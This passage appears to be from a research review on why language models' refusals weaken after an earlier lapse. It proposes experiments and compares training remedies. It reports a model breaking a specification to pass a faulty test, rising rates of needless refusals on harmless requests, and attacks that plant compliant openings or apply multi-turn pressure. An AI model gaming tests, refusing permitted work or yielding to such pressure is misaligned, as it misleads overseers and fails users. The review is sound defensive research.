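Armstrong's results come from one-word survey answers about subjects such as foods and animals, and no model was refusing anything. A lapse, by contrast, is usually a long reply to a request that the model has been trained to refuse. The results show that an earlier answer can act through one internal direction, but they don't show that a lapse does.

A link is plausible, though, because Arditi and colleagues (2024), whom Armstrong cites, found that refusal in models trained to follow instructions also depends on a single direction. Roughly, a model is more likely to refuse when its activations contain more of this direction. A lapse might weaken later refusals by reducing that amount.

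Showing this would take four steps:

1. Measure the coupling for refusals by giving the model the same request after an earlier reply that complied and after one that refused. In the invented lyrics example, compliance was 38% after one compliant reply and 10% after one refusal, which is a coupling of 1.7.
2. Check whether less of the refusal direction is present at the new request after the lapse.
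3. Set the refusal direction at that point to its level in a fresh conversation, and see whether the effect of the lapse disappears.
4. Remove the commitment direction instead, and check that this cancels the effect of the lapse without changing refusals in fresh conversations.

The commitment and refusal directions could overlap just because both reflect a general tendency to agree, since complying with a request is a way of saying yes. Showing that they are similar therefore wouldn't be enough. The third step is more informative because it intervenes on the proposed cause. If the lapse still had its effect after this intervention, it would have to work in some other way.

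The fourth step is needed because Armstrong's results make it likely that removing the commitment direction would change how the model answers a request even in a fresh conversation. If it did, a change after a lapse would not show that the model had stopped relying on its earlier reply.

Even if all four steps succeeded, they would show how a lapse affects refusals but not which account is right, because a precedent, a self-image, a pattern and an inference about permission could all act through the refusal direction. The experimenter would also have to repeat the second step with the same lapse attributed to another assistant. If the refusal direction weakened just as much, and a separate check showed that the model had registered the new attribution, neither the precedent account nor the self-image account could explain the change.

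## Testing whether the model forecasts its own later choices

Changing the apparent author of a lapse can't distinguish the precedent account from the self-image account. But only the precedent account requires the model to weigh immediate value against later value and to act on a forecast of its later replies. Researchers have studied time preference and self-prediction in language models, but they have done very little work on whether a model's forecast of its own behaviour changes what it does next.

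### Do models discount the future hyperbolically?

The Kirby questionnaire, a standard measure of impatience in people, consists of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Each choice corresponds to a value of k, the impatience in Ainslie's formula. Someone who finds $11 today exactly as good as $30 in a week has

k = (30/11 − 1) / 7 = 0.25 per day

Someone who values $54 today the same as $55 in 117 days has a k of only 0.00016. The full set of answers places a person somewhere between these extremes.

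In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave the questionnaire to seven recent models, 30 times in each of five conditions. Without pressure, all seven were patient, with median values of k between 0.0003 and 0.006. Even at 0.006, a sum has to be delayed by more than five months to lose half its value. When the opening message told the model to imagine being under pressure, k rose 2.8-fold. It rose 12.6-fold when the same sentence came after the model had already answered the questionnaire once.

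A stable discount rate shouldn't depend so heavily on where in a conversation a sentence appears. In fresh conversations, pressure affected Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Opus, but not GPT-5.6, Kimi or Claude Sonnet. Ozer and Nti think a model takes a repeated question as a request for a different answer. That is plausible, but they never had the user repeat the questionnaire without mentioning pressure, so it is unclear how much effect repetition has by itself.

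The direction of the change fits poorly with the precedent account. The model became less patient than in its earlier answers in 87% of the 209 paired conversations, and more patient in only 1.4%. If earlier choices worked as precedents, a patient first round should have helped the model resist the pressure, but the pressure had a much larger effect after a patient round than without one. The models hadn't resolved to be patient, though, so this is weak evidence about rules.

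The Kirby method assumes a hyperbolic curve without testing for one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested the shape by offering models a choice between $1,000 now and a multiple of that amount some months later, then working out how much money at each delay was worth as much to the model as $1,000 now. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit was better and the exponential fit was worse.

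Other results are less consistent. If a discount curve describes a model, the model should choose the later payment more often as that payment grows or its delay shrinks. Most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), including several that reason before answering, did not do so consistently. *EconEvals* (2025) had models choose on behalf of a user, and calculated an implied interest rate only for models whose choices were consistent enough to have one. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that future-oriented prompts could move reasoning models towards later payments. Human discount functions may be the wrong kind of description for models, a possibility that *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) leaves open.

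Some models therefore reproduce a hyperbolic pattern when asked about money. They may have learned it from human writing, which contains a lot about impatience. This doesn't show that the same pattern holds when they choose between refusing and complying.

### What could a model gain by complying?

The models in these experiments never received any money. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) used points instead, in a version of the marshmallow test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could eat an imaginary marshmallow at any time for one point, or wait 20 imaginary minutes for two. It waited the full 20 minutes in 75.9% of 19,200 runs.

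Most of the model's impatience evidently came from the character it was playing. The odds of eating in any given minute were 66 times as high when the instructions described a child as when they described an adult. When the experimenters removed both the character's age and its fondness for sweets, the model waited to the end in nearly every run.

It is even less clear what a model gains by printing song lyrics, since conversations with users normally involve no training reward. The model's tendency to help can conflict with its tendency to refuse, but this is a conflict between near and far value only if the model favors refusing while the request is still some way off and favors complying once it arrives.

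An experimenter could test for this reversal directly. In some conversations, they would tell the model that a request for lyrics is coming in ten turns and have it commit to an answer immediately. In others, the model would decide when the request arrived. If it refused more often when it committed early, its behavior would resemble that of the drinker whose preference switches a few hours before the drink.

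Another part of Ozer and Nti's study suggests that they could also have a more ordinary explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the honest option in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas about shortcuts at work. Then, in programming tasks where one test contradicted the written specification, it broke the specification to pass the faulty test in 103 of 120 attempts. When the experimenters added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. So GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have settled an ambiguous instruction in favour of the tests, rather than given in to temptation. Its answers to the dilemmas were a poor guide to how it would settle that ambiguity.

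### How well do models predict their own refusals?

Models can often predict their own refusals, at least in a fresh conversation. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and then made each request in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

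These figures are high partly because many of the requests were clearly safe or clearly harmful, and anyone who knows roughly what chat assistants refuse could predict those. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted compliance only three times. Gondil didn't ask a second model to make the same predictions, so the accuracy may reflect only general knowledge of assistants.

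Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made this comparison for simpler behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character, and trained GPT-4o to predict the same features of Llama's answers. On new tasks, Llama's predictions were correct 48.5% of the time, against 31.8% for GPT-4o. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, against 36.6% for Llama.

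Llama's advantage over GPT-4o disappeared for the behaviour most like a lapse, which was whether Llama would abandon its answer when a user asked if it was sure. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Most lapses are also long replies, and Binder and colleagues found that models did badly at predicting features of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review.

Even the advantage on simple features may not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an objection from researchers who found that models predict one another better the more alike they are. A model is most like itself, so it would have an advantage in predicting itself even without observing its own workings. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore compared models with nearly identical ones,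 and concluded that they do not introspect about this knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined tests in which models had seemed to report on their internal states, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models.

The broadest comparison comes from Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured the behaviour of twelve models in nine tests, including one of whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. They then compared several ways of predicting which situations would make a model show the behaviour more often, and scored each one by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

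| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given a record of its behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
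| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The results for the behavioural record are the most relevant here, because a lapse in the transcript is a small behavioural record. Reading their own records helped the models forecast their own choices somewhat, but a different model made better use of the same records.

Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback, whatever the subject. If a model forecasts perfect behaviour regardless of what it has just done, a lapse can't serve as a precedent for its later choices.

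Ainslie's mechanism depends on how much a model's forecast of its later choices differs between a refusal and a lapse, so the model has to predict how a change in its context would change its behaviour. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested this ability and found it limited. In one example, adding a misleading statement to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, yet both models predicted that it would make no difference. Training improved such predictions in three open models, but it didn't consistently make a model better at predicting its own behaviour than another model was at predicting it.

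There is some evidence on the other side. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, in all five model families tested, a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its answers to altered questions more than another model's explanation did. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to say whether a user's stated role affected its refusals. The training explanations described an earlier version of the model, and the model's behaviour then changed slightly. Where the two versions differed, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 63% of the time. The figures were 79% and 82% for two kinds of flattery and deference to users, so the match was weakest for refusals.

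Poor self-prediction doesn't refute the precedent account, because Ainslie's mechanism requires neither an accurate forecast nor special access to one's own mind. A drinker can judge her chances from her record, as a friend would, and be badly wrong. But the mechanism does require her forecast to change when she lapses. Gondil collected forecasts only in fresh conversations, where there had been no earlier lapse, so those results don't show whether a model's forecast changes after one.

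### Does a forecast change the present reply?

Armstrong's results show that an earlier answer can influence a later one without the model forecasting anything. To show that a forecast matters, an experimenter has to change what the model expects to happen later while keeping the history the same. A search found no experiment that does this for refusals by varying how many similar requests are still to come, and no study of whether models cite earlier lapses as precedents in their written reasoning.

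The closest experiments use games. *Coopshift* (2026) gave models the same scripted record of earlier rounds and asked for one decision. Some prompts said that the game would end after this round. Others said that there was a 99% chance of another round, that the model's action would be visible later, and that the goal was to maximise points over the long run. The second kind of prompt raised or lowered cooperation, depending on the game and the model. Because the prompts differed in three ways, the effect can't be attributed to the future rounds alone.

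*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied only the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would end after each round. When that chance reached 75%, Google's Gemini always defected, as game theory recommends when few rounds are likely to remain, while OpenAI's model always cooperated. Models can evidently respond to how many rounds are likely to remain, but not in a consistent direction. The players in these games also faced opponents who could retaliate, which a model's own later replies can't do.

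Ainslie's drinker treats her present choice as evidence of how later selves who resemble her will choose. Models may be able to do something similar with other agents. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate with each other. It measured similarity partly by how often two models gave the same answers to questions about Newcomb's problem and related puzzles. The finding suggests that a model can take similarity into account when it chooses, but not that it does so when deciding whether to refuse.

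Written reasoning offers another way to test for a forecast. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, had the model finish it ten times from each point, and measured how often it refused. An experimenter could apply this method to reasoning that contains a sentence such as "I have already printed one song". If the model complies much more often when it continues from just after that sentence than from just before it, the sentence probably matters. The experimenter could then replace it with one about the future, such as "if I print this, I will end up printing all of them". Because imitation could produce the same response, this test can support the precedent account but can't prove it.

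### The missing experiment

A direct test can use harmless requests that a model sometimes grants and sometimes declines, such as requests for song lyrics. A good second set would be tutoring requests in which a pupil asks for the full solution but the model has instructions to prefer hints. Here, short-term and long-term value plausibly conflict, because the pupil is pleased to get the answer now but learns more over the term without it.

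The experimenter first has to find requests that the model grants about half the time. In Gondil's study, between 6% and 25% of requests got mixed replies, depending on the model. Gondil reports that hardly any had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but with only about three replies per request, rates in that range were almost impossible. Ten or more replies per request would give a better estimate. The experimenter should then collect new replies for the cold baseline, because some requests will have landed near 50% by chance.

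Each test conversation would begin with one of three histories:

- **No lapse.** The model has discussed a song without printing its lyrics.
- **Lapse.** The model has printed the lyrics, in a reply saved from one of its own earlier conversations.
- **Excused lapse.** The history contains the same reply, but the user then mentions that this song, unlike the next one, is in the public domain.

In the first two histories, the user would add an unrelated remark of the same length as the excuse. In every history, the user would then ask for the lyrics of another song and say either that this is the only request left or that many similar ones will follow. The experimenter would assign these six combinations at random. In some further conversations, the user would announce many *unrelated* requests, to check whether any mention of more work changes the reply.

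Jordan found that even a harmless earlier answer can lower compliance, so the no-lapse history isn't entirely neutral. But its effect should largely cancel out when the experimenter compares the two announcements, unless the effect differs between them.

Asking people for a forecast may change what they do next. With a model, an experimenter can avoid this by copying the conversation, because a question in one copy can't affect the reply in another. In one copy, the model receives the request. In other copies, the experimenter adds either a refusal or a compliant reply, then asks how many of the next ten similar requests the model would decline. Ainslie's theory depends on the difference between the forecasts in these two cases. Because Blandfort and Pawar found flattering answers, it would be sensible to also ask the same question about an unnamed assistant.

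The copies could also include a version of the smoker's angel. In some, the user would say that a separate program will decline all the later requests, whatever the model does now. In others, the user would say that the program will grant them all. The model's present reply can't affect the later outcomes in either case, so the precedent account predicts more compliance in both than when the later replies are open. On the situation account, compliance should fall when the program will decline everything, because that suggests lyrics are forbidden here, and rise when it will grant everything, because that suggests they are allowed.

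### How many conversations it needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a difference between 40% and 50% compliance, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. The number of independent conversations needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

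Repeating a request gives less information than using a new one, because replies to the same request tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.5 and the model receives each request ten times, the number of conversations has to rise by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

That makes about 2,100 conversations per condition, or 210 requests with ten repeats each. Jordan used 60 questions with ten repeats, which at this correlation would be equivalent to about 109 independent conversations. More repeats would hardly help, because each request can count for at most two independent conversations, however often it is repeated. The experiment would therefore need at least 193 different requests. Using the same requests in every condition should reduce these numbers, since the model's responses to each request can then be compared across conditions.

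The test of the precedent account needs a larger sample, though, because it compares two differences. It measures whether a lapse raises compliance more when many requests are still to come than when none are. Detecting a 10-point difference between those two effects takes about twice as many conversations, or roughly 770 independent conversations per condition. If each request is repeated ten times, it takes 420 requests per condition. With six conditions, the repeated design would take about 25,000 conversations for each model. That is feasible, since Meincke and colleagues ran 126,000 conversations with three models.

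### What the results would mean

| Result | Account it favours |
|---|---|
| A lapse raises compliance when many similar requests will follow but not when none will, and an excuse weakens the effect | Precedent |
| A lapse raises compliance equally under both announcements, and an excuse weakens the effect | Self-image or situation |
| Lapses with and without an excuse raise compliance equally under both announcements | Continuation |
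| Announcing similar requests changes compliance, but so does announcing unrelated ones | Situation, or a general reaction to more work |
| A lapse makes no difference under either announcement | None, because there is no effect to explain |

Under the precedent account, for example, when many requests will follow, compliance might be 40% without a lapse and 60% after one. When no requests will follow, it might be 70% in both cases. If the experiment instead produced the second result in the table, changing who appears to have written the lapse could help decide whether self-image or the situation explains it.

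A ceiling effect could produce a false positive. If the model grants 98% of requests it believes are the last, a lapse can't raise compliance much further, and the lapse's effect will seem to vanish for a reason unrelated to precedent. Comparing odds instead of percentages helps a little, but it is better to choose requests that the model grants well below 100% of the time under both announcements.

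A negative result is informative only if the model took the announcement into account. One harmless way to check this would be to ask it to divide a fixed word limit among the announced number of answers. The forecasts from the copied conversations also test the precedent account separately. If a lapse raises compliance but leaves the model's forecast of its later refusals unchanged, the precedent account is probably wrong for that model, unless the forecast that guides its replies differs from the one it reports.

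## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

Until someone runs that experiment, developers have to address weakening refusals without knowing the cause, and a remedy that works for one cause may be useless for another. If a model prints the lyrics of a second song because it is extending a pattern, restoring its confidence that it will refuse later requests should have no effect. If it does so because it has inferred that the service allows lyrics, a sentence stating the rule may be enough.

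| Suspected cause | What should work | What should not | Sign that the cause lies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Restoring the model's expectation that it will refuse later, for example by marking the lapse as an exception | A summary that still mentions the lapse | The model forecasts firm refusals and complies anyway |
| Self-image | Telling the model that the lapse was out of character | Announcing how many requests will follow | A lapse credited to another assistant has the same effect |
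| Continuation | Removing or masking the earlier replies, or training the model to answer well despite them | Reminders and retractions added after the lapse | Compliance stays high once the replies are gone |
| Situation | Stating what this service allows | Removing the lapse but leaving a user's false claim of permission | The model states the rule correctly and still breaks it |
| Selection | Training on the requests that succeed in fresh conversations | Any change to the history | The same requests rarely succeed in fresh conversations |

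Deleting the whole history is a poor test of the cause, but a developer who only wants the refusals back may not mind.

The precedent account also implies that it could backfire for a developer to tell the model that a separate filter will block any lyrics it prints later. Like the smoker whose future the angel has fixed, the model would then have less reason to refuse now.

### How well a fresh start works

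The closest test of a fresh start concerns factual answers, not refusals. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, gave seven small open models 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two benchmarks, which makes 14 pairs of model and benchmark. In each conversation a user argued for a fixed wrong answer, gently at first and then insistently. Shnaidman then tried a repair and measured how much of the wrong answer's appeal remained:

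gap = p(wrong answer after the repair) − p(wrong answer in a fresh conversation)

On the harder benchmark, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% in a fresh conversation and 92% under pressure. After the user asked it to ignore the pressure, the probability was still 75%, 66 points higher than in the fresh conversation.

| Repair | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
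| The user admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction tells the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| The model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the history | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the task replaces the history | 12 |
| The pressure, or the whole history, is gone | 14 |

The strict standard for a full recovery required a gap of at most 2.5 points, accuracy no more than one point below its original level, and three similar conditions. On the easier benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 93% to 11% after a simple request to ignore the pressure, compared with 8% in a fresh conversation, and still counted as a failure. So although only 2 of 14 met the standard, asking may still have had an effect in the other 12.

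The 14 out of 14 result is less impressive than it looks, because a model with its history removed reads almost the same text as in the fresh conversation used for comparison. The neutral summary result is more useful because the summary keeps some of the conversation. Shnaidman also removed the pressure in stages, using five pairs with large gaps. The average gap fell from 46 points to 41 without the most insistent message, to 28 without the two most insistent ones, and to zero only when all the pressure was gone.

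Length wasn't the cause, because a neutral history left a gap of about −1 point. But the histories contained both the user's arguments and the models' own answers, and Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment can't separate their effects, so it can't show whether the models were sticking to their earlier answers or still deferring to the user. A version of the experiment for refusals should remove the user's arguments from some conversations and the model's lapses from others.

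People can't delete a lapse, so the usual remedy for a drinker who breaks her rule is to make a new resolution. In Ainslie's theory this can help if she believes it, because she again has something to lose by drinking. The models were similarly told to start afresh, but they mostly failed to recover fully. This is only weak evidence against the idea that they lacked confidence in themselves, because they had never resolved to do anything and the instruction came from someone else. None of the human experiments described earlier tested whether a renewed resolution works, either.

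Shnaidman found one repair that worked well with the full history in place. When the prompt included trusted evidence about the question, accuracy rose to 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after a simple request to ignore the pressure. The evidence came from the benchmark's reference answers, so it nearly gave the answer away. The nearest equivalent for a refusal is a clear statement of the rule for that case. Ozer and Nti found that one clarifying sentence ended cheating, which suggests that such a statement can work when the model was resolving an ambiguity.

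### What to remove and what to keep

Deleting everything can also remove the reason for refusing. In the *TAF-MED* conversations, users said early on that they meant to treat themselves. Without that statement, a later question about doses may look like a student's. It is probably safer to remove or summarise the model's replies and keep the user's messages. Hiding only the model's replies improved answers in the video experiments described earlier.

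A clean history doesn't help much when the lapse has left something behind, such as a file the model has already written. Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents did worse when their history showed a corrected entry but the plan still contained the error.

Testing a remedy also requires a comparison group, because models sometimes recover without any remedy. In *TAF-MED*, 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply on the second turn had a safe one on the third. A developer who had added a reminder between those turns might have credited it with a 20% recovery rate, when the third question may have been easier to refuse. The comparison group should therefore receive the same third question without the reminder.

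### Making a refusal last beyond its first words

Repairing a conversation's history fixes only that conversation, but training could make the model less dependent on what came before. Research on this began with a weakness inside single replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests. Even in the pretrained model, which had no safety training, starting the reply with a phrase like that reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

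The weakness is easier to see if we split the probability of a harmful reply into two parts:

p(harmful reply) = p(compliant opening) × p(harmful rest, given that opening)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training lowers the chance of a compliant opening to 1% but leaves a 95% chance that such an opening leads to a harmful reply. About 1% of replies would then be harmful. If an earlier lapse raises the chance of a compliant opening to 40%, the share of harmful replies rises to 38%. If training had also lowered the chance of continuing from a compliant opening to a harmful reply to 5%, the share after the same lapse would be only 2%.

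Qi and colleagues tried to lower the second part with recovery examples, in which a reply starts to comply and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests with such replies, mixed with ordinary instructions. A planted compliant opening led to a harmful answer in 42% to 57% of cases before this training, depending on the opening's length, and in 3% to 5% afterwards. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that score doesn't directly measure needless refusals.

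Ordinary training mainly changes how a response begins. One reason, Qi and colleagues point out, is that people rarely write examples in which someone begins to help and then refuses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, its later words are easy to predict, so they give training little to correct. The model learns to start a refusal and to continue whatever response has begun, which is the continuation account at the scale of a sentence.

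Later methods act further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, a staged form of training suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) needs no retraining. Partway through a reply, it inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and this often brings the refusal back. The tendency to refuse had evidently survived the compliant opening, and the marker restored it by returning the model to the point where it usually either refuses or complies.

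In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), Peng, Chen and colleagues trained models to recover from bad reasoning instead of a bad opening. They planted unsafe reasoning before some harmful requests and overcautious reasoning before some harmless ones, and rewarded the model only if it overrode the planted reasoning. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of safe answers after planted unsafe reasoning rose from 45% to 99%, compared with 79% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Helpfulness on harmless requests that look harmful rose slightly, from 90.4% to 91.9%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 78%.

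The planted reasoning had to be bad. When Peng and colleagues planted safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no planting, probably because it could get the reward by following the text it was given. Similarly, Bénabou and Tirole's drinker learns nothing when someone else locks the drinks away.

### Training on whole conversations

A lapse in an earlier turn differs from a bad start to the present reply, so methods that help with one may not help with the other. Reflection trained Beam on conversations that had already gone wrong, which directly addresses earlier lapses, but Beam's overall refusal rate doesn't show how much those examples contributed.

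In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to assess what the user wants at every turn, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. Each training conversation comes from a request known to be harmful or harmless, and they reward the model when its last written decision is correct for that request. On Llama-3.1-8B, this training raised the average share of safe outcomes over five tests from 59.9% to 90.4%. Asking for a written decision without any training raised it only to 66.3%. In a version trained with a judge, leaving out the decision hurt results more than any other change they tried.

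A model that decides again at every turn whether to refuse is like a person renewing a resolution, but it doesn't need to consider its later refusals. The method rewards only the last turn, so it improved refusals without creating the conflict between immediate and delayed rewards that Ainslie's mechanism requires.

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 400 single requests rather than conversations. Each request came with a safe and an unsafe reply, and the training gave most weight to the words that lead into a refusal. Failures over several turns still fell by more than half on Llama-3.1-8B. The exact size of the fall is somewhat uncertain, because the paper lists identical starting figures for Llama and a much larger Qwen model on all seven multi-turn tests.

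Both methods can also make models refuse harmless requests. The last column shows how often this happened on XSTest, a set of safe questions worded like dangerous ones.

| Method and model | Multi-turn failures | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1% → 9.6% | 10.0% → 20.4% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 53.9% → 6.6% | 7.2% → 26.4% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% → 27.1% | 5.5% → 17.2% |

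The two groups started from the same Llama model but got 10.0% and 5.5% on the same test set, so their scoring methods must differ and the rows aren't directly comparable. Within each row, needless refusals at least doubled. Ordinary users would see fewer of these refusals than the figures suggest, because most of their questions don't resemble dangerous ones. Li and colleagues also tried a gentler setting, which gave 12.2% needless refusals and 31.3% failures.

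If continuation is the cause, it may be better to train the model not to be swayed by its own earlier replies. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* did this for maths problems that a user explains bit by bit. A frozen copy of the model gets the whole problem in one message, while the copy in training gets the conversation, including its own premature guesses. Training makes the second copy's final answer more like the first's. A planted wrong solution cut the original model's accuracy from 90% to 33%, but the trained model still scored 89%. On the bit-by-bit problems, training raised accuracy from 65.9% to 82.5%. Prompting the untrained model to reset before answering raised it to 72.8%.

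A version for refusals could train the model to reply after a lapse more as it would in a fresh conversation. The frozen copy that supplies the fresh reply would have to be given everything relevant the user had said. Otherwise the training would also teach the model to ignore a songwriter's evidence that the songs are her own.

### Is a written policy a form of bundling?

Developers also write down how they want a model to decide. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Most of it explains reasons, but it also contains a few firm constraints, such as a ban on helping to build weapons that could cause mass casualties. These constraints are bright lines, which are stable because there is no similar rule to fall back on. Anthropic accepts that following them may be wrong in an unusual case, and applies them only in flagrant cases.

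For most other requests, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best single response to all of them. Suppose that an answer is worth b to each honest sender, that a fraction f of senders would misuse it, and that each misuse does harm H. Answering is then the better policy if

(1 − f) × b > f × H

With b = 1 and one malicious sender in a thousand, the model should answer when H is 500, since 0.999 is more than 0.5, and refuse when H is 5,000, since 0.999 is less than 5.

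Like bundling, this method replaces one choice with many and removes the option of "just this once." But the drinker bundles her own choices over time, which changes her mind only because of how she discounts the future. The inequality includes no delay or discounting, so an agent with perfectly consistent preferences would reach the same answer and have as much reason to use the method.

A lapse in one conversation also can't lower a model's confidence in another, because the copy in each conversation doesn't have access to the other's replies. The players in Ainslie's lecture game, by contrast, could see every earlier move. Copies share weights and tend to decide alike, so one reply is still good evidence of what the others will be. The situation of simultaneous copies is closer to Newcomb's problem, where a choice can be evidence of something it doesn't cause.

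Policy reasoning could still help against refusal erosion. People who send a message after twenty turns of pressure are probably more likely to misuse the answer than people who open a conversation with it. A model that took this into account would have a reason to become more careful as the pressure went on. This reasoning would count as bundling in Ainslie's sense only if the model also weighed its own later replies to the same user.

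OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, deals with a different part of the problem. Its 2025 versions rank instructions by their source and give the assistant's own earlier messages no authority. On paper, this blocks the inference behind the situation account, because having printed one song doesn't give the model permission to print another. But a written principle may not be enough in practice. In Shnaidman's experiment, a system instruction to ignore the pressure fully restored only 2 of 14 pairs, though those were small models without OpenAI's training.

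### Do rigid rules make lapses worse?

Ainslie himself distrusts strict rules. In *The Dangers of Willpower* (1999), he lists four harms of relying on them. A person starts to decide like a lawyer, looking at which category a case belongs to instead of its details. Each lapse does more damage. She gains a motive not to notice her lapses. She may also end up following a rule that is easy to enforce instead of pursuing what she most wants, as a miser does.

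The second drawback matters most here. Someone who is "just trying to cut down" on smoking can have good and bad weeks without much harm to her willpower, but someone who treats every cigarette as a crucial test may stop trying altogether after smoking one. A strict rule might affect a model similarly even without Ainslie's mechanism, because a clear breach also counts for more under the situation account.

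A strict rule can still be the better choice if the conversation is short. Suppose a model under a strict rule complies with 5% of requests until its first lapse and 50% afterward, while under a lenient rule it complies with 14% before the first lapse and 20% afterward. Over ten requests, the model complies 1.4 times on average under the strict rule and 1.7 times under the lenient one. Over twenty, the strict rule does worse, with an average of 4.2 compliant replies compared with 3.6 under the lenient rule. These numbers are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones by giving a model each version of a harmless rule and inserting the same lapse into the conversation.

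Models' needless refusals show that they do share the narrower judgement that personal rules produce, though probably for a different reason. Ainslie argues that people prefer rules with countable criteria. A dieter can enforce a calorie limit but not "eat what you will be glad of in retrospect". In models, refusals seem to spread to similar requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives this explanation for its finding that the probability of refusing a normal request reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of safety training.

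The way developers score the training is a closer parallel. Ma and colleagues used a reward that checks for a single word, a countable criterion. When they instead used a judge that read the whole reply, needless refusals on Qwen3-8B fell from 26.4% to 16.8%, but the share of safe outcomes also fell. On Llama, the judge made little difference. So a crude score may explain some of the rigidity, but not all of it.

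The crudest rule is a fixed opening, such as starting every reply with "I can't". *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested this rule on an agent. The agent refused every harmful task in one test of web navigation, but it also rejected many harmless tasks in others. Anthropic gives a different reason for preferring judgement to narrow rules. Its constitution warns that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. This applies the self-image account to training, except that the damage comes from following a bad rule rather than from a lapse.

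Training can reduce needless refusals without giving up the necessary ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models were more likely to refuse harmless requests with features similar to those they had learned to refuse. Training on harmless examples chosen to match those features cut needless refusals substantially and kept the defence against attacks strong. For the lyrics rule, such examples might include requests to discuss a song's meaning or to print a song in the public domain.
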